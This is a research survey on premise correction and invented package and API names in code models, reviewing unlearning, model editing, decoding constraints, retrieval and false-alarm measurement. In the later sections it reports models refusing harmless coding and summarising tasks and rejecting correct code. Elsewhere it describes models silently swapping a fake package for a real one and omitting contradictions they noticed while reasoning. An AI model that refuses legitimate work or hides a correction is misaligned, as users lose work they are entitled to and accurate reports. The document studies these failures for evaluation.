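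In code, $k$ varies widely with the kind of mistake. It should be high for the `++` operator and for a wrong diagnosis of a short function, and lower for rarely used functions. In their survey, Lee and colleagues trace many invented calls to public code with outdated or incomplete documentation, from which models learn functions that no longer exist or never worked as described. Training a model to contradict its users doesn't fill those gaps in its knowledge, and may make matters worse if the model then contradicts a developer who has read the current manual.

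For packages, the best evidence comes from Dasu and colleagues, who compared several kinds of flawed request. The 17 models they tested went along with a misspelled name of a real package in 14% of cases and fell for an altered version of a classic problem in 5%. They accepted fictional packages about seven times as often as misspellings, or nearly every time. Models can catch a misspelling because it resembles a name they have seen thousands of times, but a fictional name that follows the normal conventions has no similar real name to compare it with.

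That pattern suggests that models fail to correct false package names because they lack the knowledge, but another of their findings complicates this. About two thirds of the failed replies were confident throughout, and the stronger models were more likely to express doubt before going ahead. Dasu and colleagues think the stronger models noticed the problem. If so, $w$ is low for those models even with package names, and training could turn the doubt into a correction. But a model might also hedge about any package it has seldom seen. Comparing how often it hedges about invented packages and about real but obscure ones would show which explanation is right.

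A model that doesn't know whether a package exists can still tell the developer that the name is unfamiliar. FalseQA doesn't teach this, because its explanations are confident statements of fact, such as that Edison was not a computer scientist. The reward in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* comes closer because it allows conditional answers, such as code with a note that it works only if the package exists. The developer might still run the install command without reading the note.

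### Where the mistake begins

The last of the four claims holds for induced hallucinations but not for natural ones. Training could still help with natural hallucinations if the model learned to question its own words as well as the user's. Models that reason at length before answering could do this, because an invented name appears in their draft, where they can check it before they answer.

So far, longer reasoning has not reliably produced that kind of scrutiny, even of other people's mistakes. Arena found that several families of models did worse on BullshitBench with reasoning switched on, and suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given. Ashita Orbis attributes part of the effect to the grading, because reasoning lengthened most models' replies but shortened Claude's. In one pair of replies, Gemini 3 Pro dismissed a nonsensical legal question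 outright with reasoning off, but called it magnificent and answered it with reasoning on.

Li and colleagues found a different failure in mathematics, where some reasoning models identified the contradiction while reasoning but left it out of the answer. Flawed problems also led to longer reasoning, and o3-mini's replies to flawed easy problems were 3.9 times as long as its replies to the sound versions. In Dasu and colleagues' coding tests, reasoning models sometimes used their entire output limit on reasoning and never answered.

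The training data give little reason to expect more, since every false statement in FalseQA and CREPE comes from a question someone else wrote. A dataset could also include false statements from the model's own earlier replies and reward the model for withdrawing them, but neither of these does.

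## Training and checks aimed directly at package and API names

Researchers can automatically find package names that a model has invented by looking them up in a registry. Some retrain the model on its own inventions, and others leave the model unchanged and check or supplement what it writes. These methods mainly target names that the model makes up, rather than false names in a user's request. If a developer asks for `pyyamlplus`, which doesn't exist, the model can use the name, switch to PyYAML without saying so, or tell her that there is no such package. If it switches without saying so, she may leave `pyyamlplus` in her project's dependencies, and an attacker who registers the name could then target her project. Most tests of these methods only count the package names in a reply, so they score an unannounced switch the same as a clear correction.

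### Adaptive unlearning

The simplest training method is to fine-tune a model on package recommendations that contain no invented names. The 2024 study of 16 models tried this on two of them. The rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama, but both models became much worse at programming. According to *PackMonitor*, DeepSeek-Coder's score on HumanEval fell from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's fell from 18.3% to 4.3%.

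Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, developed adaptive unlearning to avoid that damage. Unlearning means training a model to stop producing something, and this version keeps searching for new inventions as it trains. It starts from 20 prompts that ask for Python code and repeats these steps:

1. **Sample.** The model writes code for each prompt and then answers a separate question about which packages the code needs.
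2. **Look up.** A program checks every package name in the answer against a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. **Sort.** The program puts each token of the answer into one of three groups: real package names, invented names, and everything else.
4. **Train.** The model trains on the answer, with a different treatment for each group. It goes over the same saved answers many times before it writes new ones.
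5. **Reword.** When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of sampling, the model rewrites it. The new version must have the same goal and need the same libraries. Each prompt goes through up to six rewrites.

Training minimizes a loss, a number that is high when the model does something undesirable. The loss here is a weighted sum with one term for each group of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}^{T_{\text{retain}}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{forget}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}^{T_{\text{forget}}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}^{T_{\text{reg}}}(\theta).$$

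Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $T_{\text{retain}}$ is the set of positions in the answer that hold real package names, $T_{\text{forget}}$ is the set that holds invented names, and $T_{\text{reg}}$ is the set of all other positions. The weights $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$, $\lambda_{\text{forget}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ are 1, 1.25 and 1, so invented names count slightly more.

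CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. For any set of positions $T$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}^{T}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. Lowering this loss makes the tokens more likely. It therefore strengthens the real package names and, in the last term of the sum, keeps the surrounding text stable. In an early version, Spracklen and colleagues left the surrounding text out of the loss. The model then became much worse at coding and sometimes kept writing without stopping.

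NPO stands for negative preference optimization, which makes the invented names less likely. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives an invented name, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss for that name is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta \log r) = \log(1 + r^{\beta}),$$

averaged over the invented names. As before, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the suppression. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is 0.69 at the start, when $r = 1$, and 0.10 once the name is a tenth as likely as before. There is then little left to gain by pushing the name down further. An older method, gradient ascent, has no such limit and can go on pushing until it damages the rest of the model.

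One prompt was a request for a fast web framework. The original model recommended `wsgi` and `asgi`, which are standards for connecting web servers to Python programs, not packages. During training, the probabilities of these two names fell towards zero, while those of `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose from almost nothing to near certainty. The training rewards names that exist, whether or not they are useful. `uvicorn` is a sensible suggestion, but `wsgiref` already comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it.

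Spracklen and colleagues tested the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters:

| Model | Training | Invented package names | Average coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| 7B | Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| 7B | Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| 16B | None | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| 16B | Gradient ascent | 13.8% | 77.4% |
| 16B | Adaptive unlearning | 6.1% | 73.2% |

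For the smaller model, adaptive unlearning is clearly the best choice. For the larger one, gradient ascent halved the rate of invented names with almost no loss of coding ability. Adaptive unlearning reduced the rate much further but lowered coding ability by about four points overall and nearly eight on HumanEval. Spracklen and colleagues suspect that the larger model's design caused this drop, since it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, but they did not test this.

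These results don't show how well the model does on tasks unlike those in the 20 training prompts. Spracklen and colleagues call the test prompts completely held out, but ChatGPT made all 40 by rewording each of those prompts twice. Training had already used up to six rewordings of each prompt, so a test prompt was much like one more rewording of a familiar task.

When the model trained only on the original wordings, it invented about 11 or 13% of its package names on the reworded test prompts (the paper gives both figures). With six rewrites in training, the rate in the same comparison was 3.9%. Training on a few fixed examples therefore solved only part of the problem, even when only the wording of the tasks changed.

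The best results may also be slightly inflated by luck. For some runs, Spracklen and colleagues report the best-performing checkpoint (saved version of the model) and don't mention using a separate set of prompts to choose it.

As in the 2024 study, most of the names come from answers to follow-up questions about packages, so a model could score well and still write `import pyyamlplus` in its code. Spracklen and colleagues point out that the model's output changed about 18 times as much on package questions as on code, which they take as a sign of precision. It could also mean that the imports in the code changed little. Their measure can't show which explanation is right, because it averages over all the code and package names are a small part of that.

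None of the 20 original prompts appears to name a fake package. They mention real libraries such as Django, PyTorch and `pynamodb`. The closest to a false premise is a request to assemble a genome with pandas and SciPy, two general data libraries that have no function for it. The experiment therefore didn't directly test what happens when a developer asks for a fake package such as `pyyamlplus`. The training might make the model less likely to repeat the name, but its presence in the request makes repetition more likely, because the model can simply copy it.

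The loss also doesn't reward the model for telling the developer about her mistake. Adding prompts with fake packages to the training could even discourage corrections. A model can hardly explain that `pyyamlplus` doesn't exist without writing the name, so if the program marked every mention of it as invented, training would penalize the right answer. To extend the method to users' mistakes, the program would have to distinguish recommending a name from rejecting it.

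### Editing the boundary between real and invented names

Adaptive unlearning updates all the model's parameters, while model editing changes only a few, usually to correct a single fact. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* adapts model editing in a method called BOUND. The method starts from answers that mix real packages with invented ones, such as the list for the European weather centre's tools. The researchers conclude that the model has learned some suitable packages but doesn't reliably distinguish them from plausible fakes. BOUND tries to sharpen this distinction, which they call the package-validity boundary, instead of teaching the model one correct answer per prompt.

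BOUND first finds the parts of the model that most affect the boundary between real and invented names. For each training prompt, it compares the model's scores for invented names with its scores for real ones, then estimates how strongly each of the model's weight matrices (the tables of numbers used in most of its computation) influences the difference. It attaches a small trainable addition to each of the five most influential matrices without changing the original numbers. The additions take up about 731 kilobytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a full copy of a retrained model.

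The additions train on a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_v \mathcal{L}_{\text{valid}} + \lambda_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{hall}} + \lambda_l \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{valid}}$ is a cross-entropy loss that encourages the model to list the real packages it found for the prompt. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hall}}$ penalizes each invented name $h$ by $-\log(1 - p(h))$, where $p(h)$ is the probability the model gives to that name. The penalty is 0.69 for an invented name with a probability of one half and 0.01 for one with a probability of 1%. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ grows when the edited model's predictions drift from the original's on the same prompt and on prompts about real packages. The weights $\lambda_v$, $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_l$ are 1, 0.15 and 0.03.

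All three parts are necessary. Without the reward for real names, the share of answers that contained at least one real package fell from 82% to 15%, because the model mostly stopped naming packages. Some rival methods had the same problem. After all of Llama-3.1 was retrained on the same examples, it invented no packages when asked for install commands, but it also named no real ones. A low rate of invented names is therefore meaningless unless the model still recommends something.

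The researchers tested DeepSeekCoder, Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 on prompts that had often led the model in question to invent packages. They edited each model with 50 prompts at a time and kept several hundred others for testing. These averages over the three models come from the paper's results:

| Task | Invented names before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Listing packages, training prompts | 44.6% | 9.0% |
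| Listing packages, new prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Writing install commands, new prompts | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Writing code, new prompts | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The figures for new prompts are better evidence of transfer than those for adaptive unlearning, because the test prompts describe different tasks. The 15.3% may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose prompts on which the unedited model had done badly in five attempts. If the "before" figure comes from those same attempts, part of the improvement is regression to the mean.

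The last row matters most for a developer who wants working code. Training on package lists removed about two thirds of the invented names from new lists but only about an eighth from code. Some of the remaining errors may not be real, because the researchers used the unedited model to turn imports into package names, and it could have invented a name for a valid import. Still, the smaller improvement in code is a reason to doubt that training on general questions will help with packages, since correcting questions about suns and tigers is much further from writing an import line than listing packages is.

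The study includes no prompts in which the user names a fake package. An edited model might give `pyyamlplus` a lower probability, but its training answers were lists of real packages, with no mention of the names left out. This training teaches the model to avoid false names, but not to tell the user that a name is false.

### Blocking invented names as the model writes

*PackMonitor* makes it impossible for the model to write an unregistered package name after `pip install`, the command that installs Python packages. A model writes one token at a time, choosing among candidates according to their probabilities. PackMonitor acts only when an install command appears in a block of code. It compares the name so far with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI and sets to zero the probability of any token that could not lead to one of them. The model can end the name only when it has written a complete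 entry from the list.

Suppose the model has written `pip install pyyaml` and is about to add `plus`. If no registered name begins with `pyyamlplus`, PackMonitor blocks that token. The model can then stop, which gives the real package PyYAML, or continue to a different registered name. Blocking works well in this case because the fake name begins with the right one.

PackMonitor works less well for the paper's own example, `google-protobuf`, a wrong name for the package `protobuf`. Many real packages begin with `google-`, so PackMonitor doesn't block that prefix. It also doesn't delete tokens the model has already written, so the model can no longer choose `protobuf` and has to finish with a registered name that begins with `google-`, even if that package has nothing to do with the task.

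Without PackMonitor, between 1.8% and 11.6% of replies contained an invented package. With it, the rate of invented names after install commands fell to zero for all five models tested. This was almost inevitable, since PackMonitor and the researchers' test both rely on PyPI's list. The researchers did not measure whether the replacements suited the task. Four models recommended about as many packages as before, but CodeLlama's total rose from 1,004 to 1,514, and the researchers do not explain why.

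The models' HumanEval scores did not change. HumanEval exercises need no installation, so PackMonitor would almost never have stepped in. The unchanged scores show that it leaves ordinary code alone, but they don't measure the quality of the packages it steers models towards. It also adds little delay, with replies taking 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer on average by the paper's own timings.

If a developer asks for `pyyamlplus`, PackMonitor makes the install command safe as long as nobody has registered that name, but it does not check the rest of the reply. The model could write `pip install pyyaml`, then `import pyyamlplus`, and praise `pyyamlplus` in between. The code would fail, and the developer would not know why. According to the paper, the method doesn't yet cover dependency lists in files such as `requirements.txt`, which may already contain the false name. Because PackMonitor leaves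 ordinary sentences alone, it would not stop a model from telling her that the package doesn't exist, so it could work well alongside training that teaches the model to do so.

### Tests with fake packages in the request

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* comes closest to testing these methods on users' mistakes. The researchers collected nonexistent package names that other models had invented, checked that they were missing from PyPI and npm, and wrote 1,000 requests per language to install and use them. They tested eight small open models on these requests, with and without several inference-time defences, which need no training.

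Some of the defences only change how the model chooses its next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, and nudging lets another model choose when the first is unsure. Self-refinement has the model check and revise its own list, much as in the 2024 study. Retrieval searches the registry for packages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt. This table gives the results for Python. The percentages are plain averages over the eight models, and the last column adds up their invented names:

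| Defence | Invented names, ordinary requests | Invented names, requests naming a fake | Number invented, requests naming a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 73% | 8,845 |
| Greedy decoding | 19% | 77% | 8,622 |
| Nudging | 19% | 76% | 8,655 |
| Self-refinement | 19% | 53% | 5,121 |
| Retrieval | 11% | 38% | 5,505 |

When a request named a fake package, the rate of invented names more than tripled. Mistral-7B, the best model on ordinary requests, went from 12% to 66% in Python, so its low initial rate gave little protection against a user's mistake. This fits Dasu and colleagues' finding that models almost always accepted fictional packages.

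Greedy decoding and nudging did not help, which makes sense because neither adds information about which packages exist. A name in the request is already likely to appear in the reply, and a method that favours likely output will tend to keep it.

Retrieval and self-refinement did better, but the percentages exaggerate some of the gains. A model can lower its rate by naming more real packages while inventing just as many. With retrieval, the larger DeepSeek model's rate fell from 73% to 41%, but its invented names rose from 423 to 1,156. Self-refinement cut Llama-8B's rate from 71% to 33%, but invented names fell only from 1,275 to 1,069, while real ones more than quadrupled. A developer who gets `pyyamlplus` with four real packages is hardly better off than one who gets `pyyamlplus` alone. Gemma-4B did improve, with retrieval cutting its invented names from 1,232 to 277.

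Self-refinement, like FPBench's instruction to look for errors, makes the model reconsider something it had accepted. It helped the more capable small models most, perhaps because they could identify some of the names as fake but had not acted on this. Premise-correction training would be most useful to such models. But DeepSeek's smallest model did no better in Python after checking its work.

None of these figures shows whether a model told the user about the mistake. The study's standard prompt for package recommendations asks for a list with "no additional text". If the researchers kept that instruction for the requests with fake names, a model that followed it could not have pointed out the mistake. With retrieval, Llama-8B gave only 194 package names in reply to 1,000 JavaScript requests, compared with 1,657 without it. It may have been refusing requests, or it may have stopped following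 the expected format, but the count doesn't show which.

The effect of retrieval also depends heavily on what is retrieved. On ordinary JavaScript requests, retrieval raised the rate of invented names for seven of the eight models, by about 13 points on average across all eight. In Rust, it lowered the rate by about 25 points, but Zheng and colleagues found retrieval ineffective there. The difference may come from the tasks, since a model that only has to list packages can copy the names it has just received, whereas Zheng and colleagues had models write code. The comparison of defences did not include retrieval in its own test on code.

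### Documentation for functions and parameters

Retrieval makes more sense for APIs than for package names, because the documentation of a single function is short enough to fit in a prompt and normally lists everything the function accepts. In the study that introduced CloudAPIBench, Jain and colleagues gave models the documentation of cloud functions before the models wrote calls to them. GPT-4o's share of valid calls to rare functions rose from 38.6% to 47.9%. Retrieval could do harm for common functions, which the models had already learned well. In one case, a search method that fetched the wrong pages lowered the share of valid calls by 39 percentage points.

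Jain and colleagues therefore fetched documentation only when the model seemed to need it. One way to decide is to check whether the function the model calls appears in an index of real functions. Another is to fetch documentation when the model's confidence is low. Using documentation selectively improved GPT-4o's overall score by 8.2 points.

These two triggers would probably behave differently if the false name came from the user. An index lookup would catch a fake function wherever the name came from, but confidence is less reliable when the model only has to copy the name. Neither would catch the mistake of the developer who asked for a `punctuation_pattern` in scikit-learn's `CountVectorizer`, since `CountVectorizer` is real and only the parameter is false. The documentation would help her, because it shows that there is no such parameter and that the tool ignores punctuation by default,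 so she doesn't need one.

A parameter's absence from the documentation is strong evidence that it doesn't exist, but the model still has to notice the absence and mention it. If the model drops `punctuation_pattern` without saying so, the code will work, and the developer will still believe the parameter exists. An index lookup might not correct her either, because its purpose is to make the model try the call again.

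Some methods for reducing invented packages have counterparts for APIs. *PackMonitor* describes an earlier method by Agrawal and colleagues that analyses a project while the model writes code and steers the model away from functions the project doesn't have. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that API specifications could replace PyPI in adaptive unlearning, but they tested only package names. Either method could reduce invented calls, but wouldn't by itself teach a model to correct the user.

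Several of these methods already look up names and find, for example, that `pyyamlplus` is not in the registry or that `punctuation_pattern` is not a parameter. They use the result to change the model's output but don't tell the developer. An assistant could instead put the result into the model's context before it answers. In the earlier formula, $C = kw$, this would raise $k$, the chance that the model can tell the name is false, and premise-correction training could then raise $w$, the chance that it objects. This combination seems more promising than training alone for package names, where a model's memory is weakest, but no study described here has tested it.

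## False alarms and how transfer to code could be measured

A model that objects more often will sometimes object when the developer is right. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to import `acme_billing`, her company's own billing library, whose name the assistant has never seen. If training has taught it that unfamiliar names are usually mistakes, it may tell her that the package doesn't exist, or rewrite her code to use a public package with a similar purpose. Challenging a true premise in this way is a false alarm. Private, new and obscure packages are the most likely to cause false alarms, because a model working from memory can't easily tell them from invented ones.

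### Why a small false-alarm rate can be too high

In a hypothetical example, developers send 1,000 requests, 50 of which contain a false premise. A model objects to 90% of those 50 and to 5% of the other 950. It therefore makes 45 correct objections and about 48 wrong ones, so more than half of its objections are mistaken.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of requests with a false premise, $d$ the share of those that the model challenges, and $f$ its false-alarm rate on all other requests. The share of its objections that are correct is

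$$P = \frac{qd}{qd + (1-q)f}.$$

With $q$ at 5% and $d$ at 90%, $P$ drops below one half once $f$ passes 4.7%. If only one request in 1,000 contains a false premise, that threshold falls to 0.09%, and a model with a false-alarm rate of 5% would make about 55 wrong objections for every correct one. Nobody seems to know $q$ for real coding requests, so no false-alarm rate can be called safe in general.

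An average rate also hides which developers get the false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 950 sound requests name a package the model doesn't know, and all 48 false alarms fall on them. A developer who uses only NumPy would never see one, while a developer who works with her company's own libraries would see one in nearly half of her requests.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the model responds. If it notes that it doesn't recognize `acme_billing` and then gives the developer the code she asked for, she loses a few seconds. A refusal leaves her without an answer, and an unannounced switch to another package may take her an afternoon to sort out. A missed fake package can lead to a broken build or to malware. One wrong note for every correct one may therefore be acceptable before an install command, though developers who see many wrong notes will probably stop reading them.

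### How training can teach a model to deny the truth

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced a false alarm in Tülu 3, an open model, to its published training data. The data include about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the model learned to correct them. It also learned to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did, so it seems to have learned to reject questions phrased this way.

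To check this, the researchers trained versions of the model on different mixtures of questions with true and false premises about inventions. Either removing false-premise questions or adding true-premise ones made the model deny fewer real inventions, and the trained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. This suggests that matched true examples can reduce false alarms with little loss in rejecting false claims. For code, each training request that names a fake package would need a matching request with the same wording and a real package, preferably an obscure one. The experiment covered only training on written examples, and later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken such habits.

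Commercial models show similar faults. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a PHP function for buying vouchers, modeled on an existing function for listing invoices, and called the request dangerous and probably illegal. Murray and colleagues found these cases with a tool that searches for such failures, so the cases don't show how often ordinary users encounter them.

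Training can also replace one mistake with another. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, taught a small Qwen model to read "at most n" as "less than n" and then tried to train the misreading away. The model predicted a short program's output from a description of the program, and a copy of the model without the misreading supplied the reference answers. On lists that contained the limit, where the misreading gives a wrong count, accuracy rose from 3–5% to 23–58% in four runs.

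The model then began to fail on lists that did not contain the limit, which it could previously count under either reading. It increasingly included the nearest number above the limit. A model with this fault would answer three when asked how many of 2, 5 and 9 are at most 6. After three rounds of training, between 18% and 38% of the answers on lists without the limit were too high. The training would have looked successful if the test had included only lists that contain the limit.

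Something similar could happen with package names. A model trained on `pyyamlplus` and other fake names made by adding an ending to a known one might learn that all such names are fake. It would then object to `faiss-cpu`, which is real.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

Asking a model to look for faults can produce false alarms without any training. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked the model, if it said no, to explain the problem and fix the code. This table shows how often the models rejected correct programs from two of the three benchmarks:

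| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 36% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 35% | 40% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 61% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 84% | 75% | 88% |

The longer prompt asks for the verdict first, then the explanation and the fix, so the extra rejections probably don't come from flaws the model found while writing those. Mentioning a fix may itself suggest that the code is broken. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs with the shorter prompt and rejected nearly all of them with the longer one, but its rejections of correct programs rose from 184 to 451.

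These rates probably overstate the reviewers' errors somewhat. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a benchmark's official solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings of the task, so a reviewer with another reading would be marked wrong. Their analysis of the reasons for rejection suggests that this explains only part of the problem. In nearly half of the wrong rejections, the reviewer claimed that the logic was faulty, often without an example that would show it. In another 14%, the reviewer relied on a requirement the task didn't contain, and in 13%, the reviewer claimed a boundary error, such as `<` where the code should have `<=`. In the shop example, such a reviewer might report that the correct function, which rounds up, counts one page too many.

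Even when the models correctly rejected a buggy program, they were often unreliable about the cause. Their explanations matched the known symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, but matched the known type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The second range understates their accuracy, judging by the example that Jin and Chen print. A program that counts the digits of a number should repeat a step until the number reaches 0, but it stops at 12. The model identified exactly this fault, but its explanation counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic, while the official label was a wrong value.

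The most useful result comes from a check that Jin and Chen added to the longer prompt. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed, they generally overruled the rejection. Averaged over the models, wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, but the models accepted slightly more programs that had bugs. A developer should expect a smaller improvement, because the correct programs were bound to pass the benchmark's own tests and she may have no such tests. The same principle applies to false premises. Before contradicting a developer, an assistant can run the case that would prove her wrong, or look for the package in her project and in the registry.

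### How refusals distort hallucination rates

A model can also lower its measured hallucination rate by answering less often, because a reply without code can't contain an invented package. This is mainly why GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of replies with an invented name in Churilov's study, although it had the highest rate per package mention. Churilov counts every reply without usable code as a refusal, although some were empty, and he ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money.

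Dividing by the replies that contained usable code gives a different ranking:

| Model | Prompts refused | Invented name, share of all replies | Invented name, share of replies with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 2.15% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 3.39% | 3.7% |

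The last column, calculated from the other two, puts GPT-5.4-mini in the middle. The comparison is still unfair if the models refused different prompts, since Churilov notes that the prompts a model answers may not be a random sample. A model that declined the hardest tasks would look better than it is.

Premise-correction training could also appear to reduce invented packages only because the model refuses more requests. If it taught a model to decline a third of ordinary coding requests at random, the share of replies with an invented package would fall by a third, although the model knew no more about packages. The share of package mentions that are invented would not fall, but a model can lower that share by naming more real packages, as some did with retrieval. Neither rate is reliable unless it is reported with the number of refusals and a measure of working code.

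### Tests that include sound requests

The best way to separate real detection from general suspicion is to give the model a flawed request and a sound one that differ only in that flaw. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) does this for requests to recommend films, books, restaurants and other products. In one sound request, a user asks whether a restaurant will be open on Sunday at ten. In the flawed version, the user assumes the restaurant is closed on Sundays and asks for alternatives. The information supplied with both requests shows that it opens on Sundays.

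They gave 400 such pairs to 11 models, which produced 4,400 replies of each kind. The models challenged 2,176 of the flawed requests (49.45%) and only 24 of the sound ones (0.55%). For the paired score, a model succeeds only if it challenges the flawed request and accepts its twin:

$$\text{PPD} = P(D_{\text{sound}} = 0,\; D_{\text{flawed}} = 1),$$

where $D$ is 1 when the model objects. The models together scored 49.05%. A model that objected to everything would detect every flaw but get a paired score of zero.

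With these rates, the 1,000 hypothetical requests would produce about 25 correct objections and 5 wrong ones. That ratio is much better than before, although the model would miss half of the false premises. If only one request in 1,000 were flawed, the model would still make about 11 wrong objections for each correct one. It would probably do worse on package names. In *RPCBench*, the evidence against a false premise is usually in the prompt, as it is when a developer misdiagnoses a short function. A model without tools has no comparable evidence about `acme_billing`.

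*FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images over several turns, found a similarly low rate. The models wrongly corrected about 1% of the turns whose premises were true.

A low false-alarm rate on one kind of request is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers. They asked it 110 questions with false premises and 150 ordinary, answerable questions. It confidently answered 69.1% of the false-premise questions and declined only one of the ordinary ones (0.7%). But when they asked it to summarize 310 harmless texts, it refused 57 of them (18.4%), while three other small models refused none. The 150 ordinary questions alone would have suggested that the model hardly ever refuses without good reason.

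Pandey and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no training. They asked the model the same question several times and withheld the answer if the replies disagreed. Confident answers to false premises fell from 75% to 3%, but the model also answered fewer questions overall. This would probably work less well for package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that many invented names reappear every time a prompt is repeated, and the model can copy a fake name from the user's request into every reply.

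### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would train copies of the same model in four ways and then give all of them the same coding requests:

1. **No premise training.** The copy trains on ordinary questions and coding tasks whose premises are all true.
2. **General premises without code.** The copy learns to correct false premises about science, history, everyday life and other subjects. The examples include instructions as well as questions.
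3. **General premises plus code.** Half of those examples give way to coding requests with fake packages, nonexistent parameters and mistaken diagnoses.
4. **Packages only.** The copy trains on the package names it has invented itself, as in adaptive unlearning, and sees no mistakes by users.

All four copies should get the same number of examples and the same length of training. In the second and third, every false premise needs a matching true one. The copy without premise training matters because any further training can shift a model's behaviour. In one of two control runs by Chauhan and colleagues, the share of answers reflecting a mistaken belief about how Python rounds numbers fell from 61% to 37%, although no training task contradicted that belief. Results also vary by chance. Two of their runs with the same starting model and method ended with 28% and 58% correct answers on the "at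 most" problems, so each kind of training needs several runs. The experiment should include at least one small model and one large one, because a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a false premise even if it has learned to object to them.

The researchers would also need a private copy of PyPI, frozen on a fixed date, so that a fake package stays fake for the whole experiment. Otherwise, labels can go out of date. The false claims that Chen and colleagues put inside work tasks include "fictional versions", and one task is to compare Gemini 4.5 with GPT-6.5. Those versions would stop being fictional if the companies released them. The researchers could also write working packages that no model has seen and add them to the private copy. These could stand in for new and internal packages, and the researchers could include the packages' code in some requests and leave it out of others.

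Each copy of the model would then face five measurements:

- **Induced hallucination.** Requests name a fake package or parameter, and the test records whether the model uses it, replaces it without comment or tells the developer.
- **Natural hallucination.** Ordinary tasks name no package. The test counts invented names in first replies, per package mention and per reply, and reports refusals separately.
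- **Mistaken diagnoses.** A buggy program comes with a wrong explanation of the fault. The test checks whether the model disputes the explanation and whether its fix also passes cases the developer did not mention.
- **False alarms.** These are challenges to the sound twins of the requests above, counted separately for popular, obscure and newly made packages and for correct diagnoses.
- **Working code.** The code must install from the private registry, run and do the job.

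The researchers should give each copy the requests with false premises twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction to check the premises. If the trained copy detects more false premises only when the instruction is absent, training has probably made the model more willing to use what it already knew. If it also detects more with the instruction, without raising more false alarms, it may have become better at telling true premises from false ones.

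Natural hallucination takes the most prompts to measure because it is rare. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 3,800 prompts in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% of replies to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall in induced hallucination from 50% to 40% takes about 390 per group. False alarms are also rare, so a few hundred sound requests would be too few to reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

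The results could point to several different answers. In this table, every change is relative to the copy that had no premise training:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| General training lowers induced hallucination and acceptance of wrong diagnoses, while false alarms stay flat and more code works | Premise correction transfers to users' mistakes in code |
| General training helps with wrong diagnoses but not with fake packages | The habit transfers, but the model lacks knowledge of package names |
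| General training increases objections to fake and real packages alike | The model has become more suspicious, not better at finding mistakes |
| Only general training plus code helps with users' mistakes | Models can learn the skill in code but need examples from code |
| General training also lowers natural hallucination per mention and per reply, with no more refusals and no fewer working programs | The habit extends to names the model produces itself |
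| Package training lowers natural hallucination but leaves false names in requests uncorrected | The two problems need separate training |

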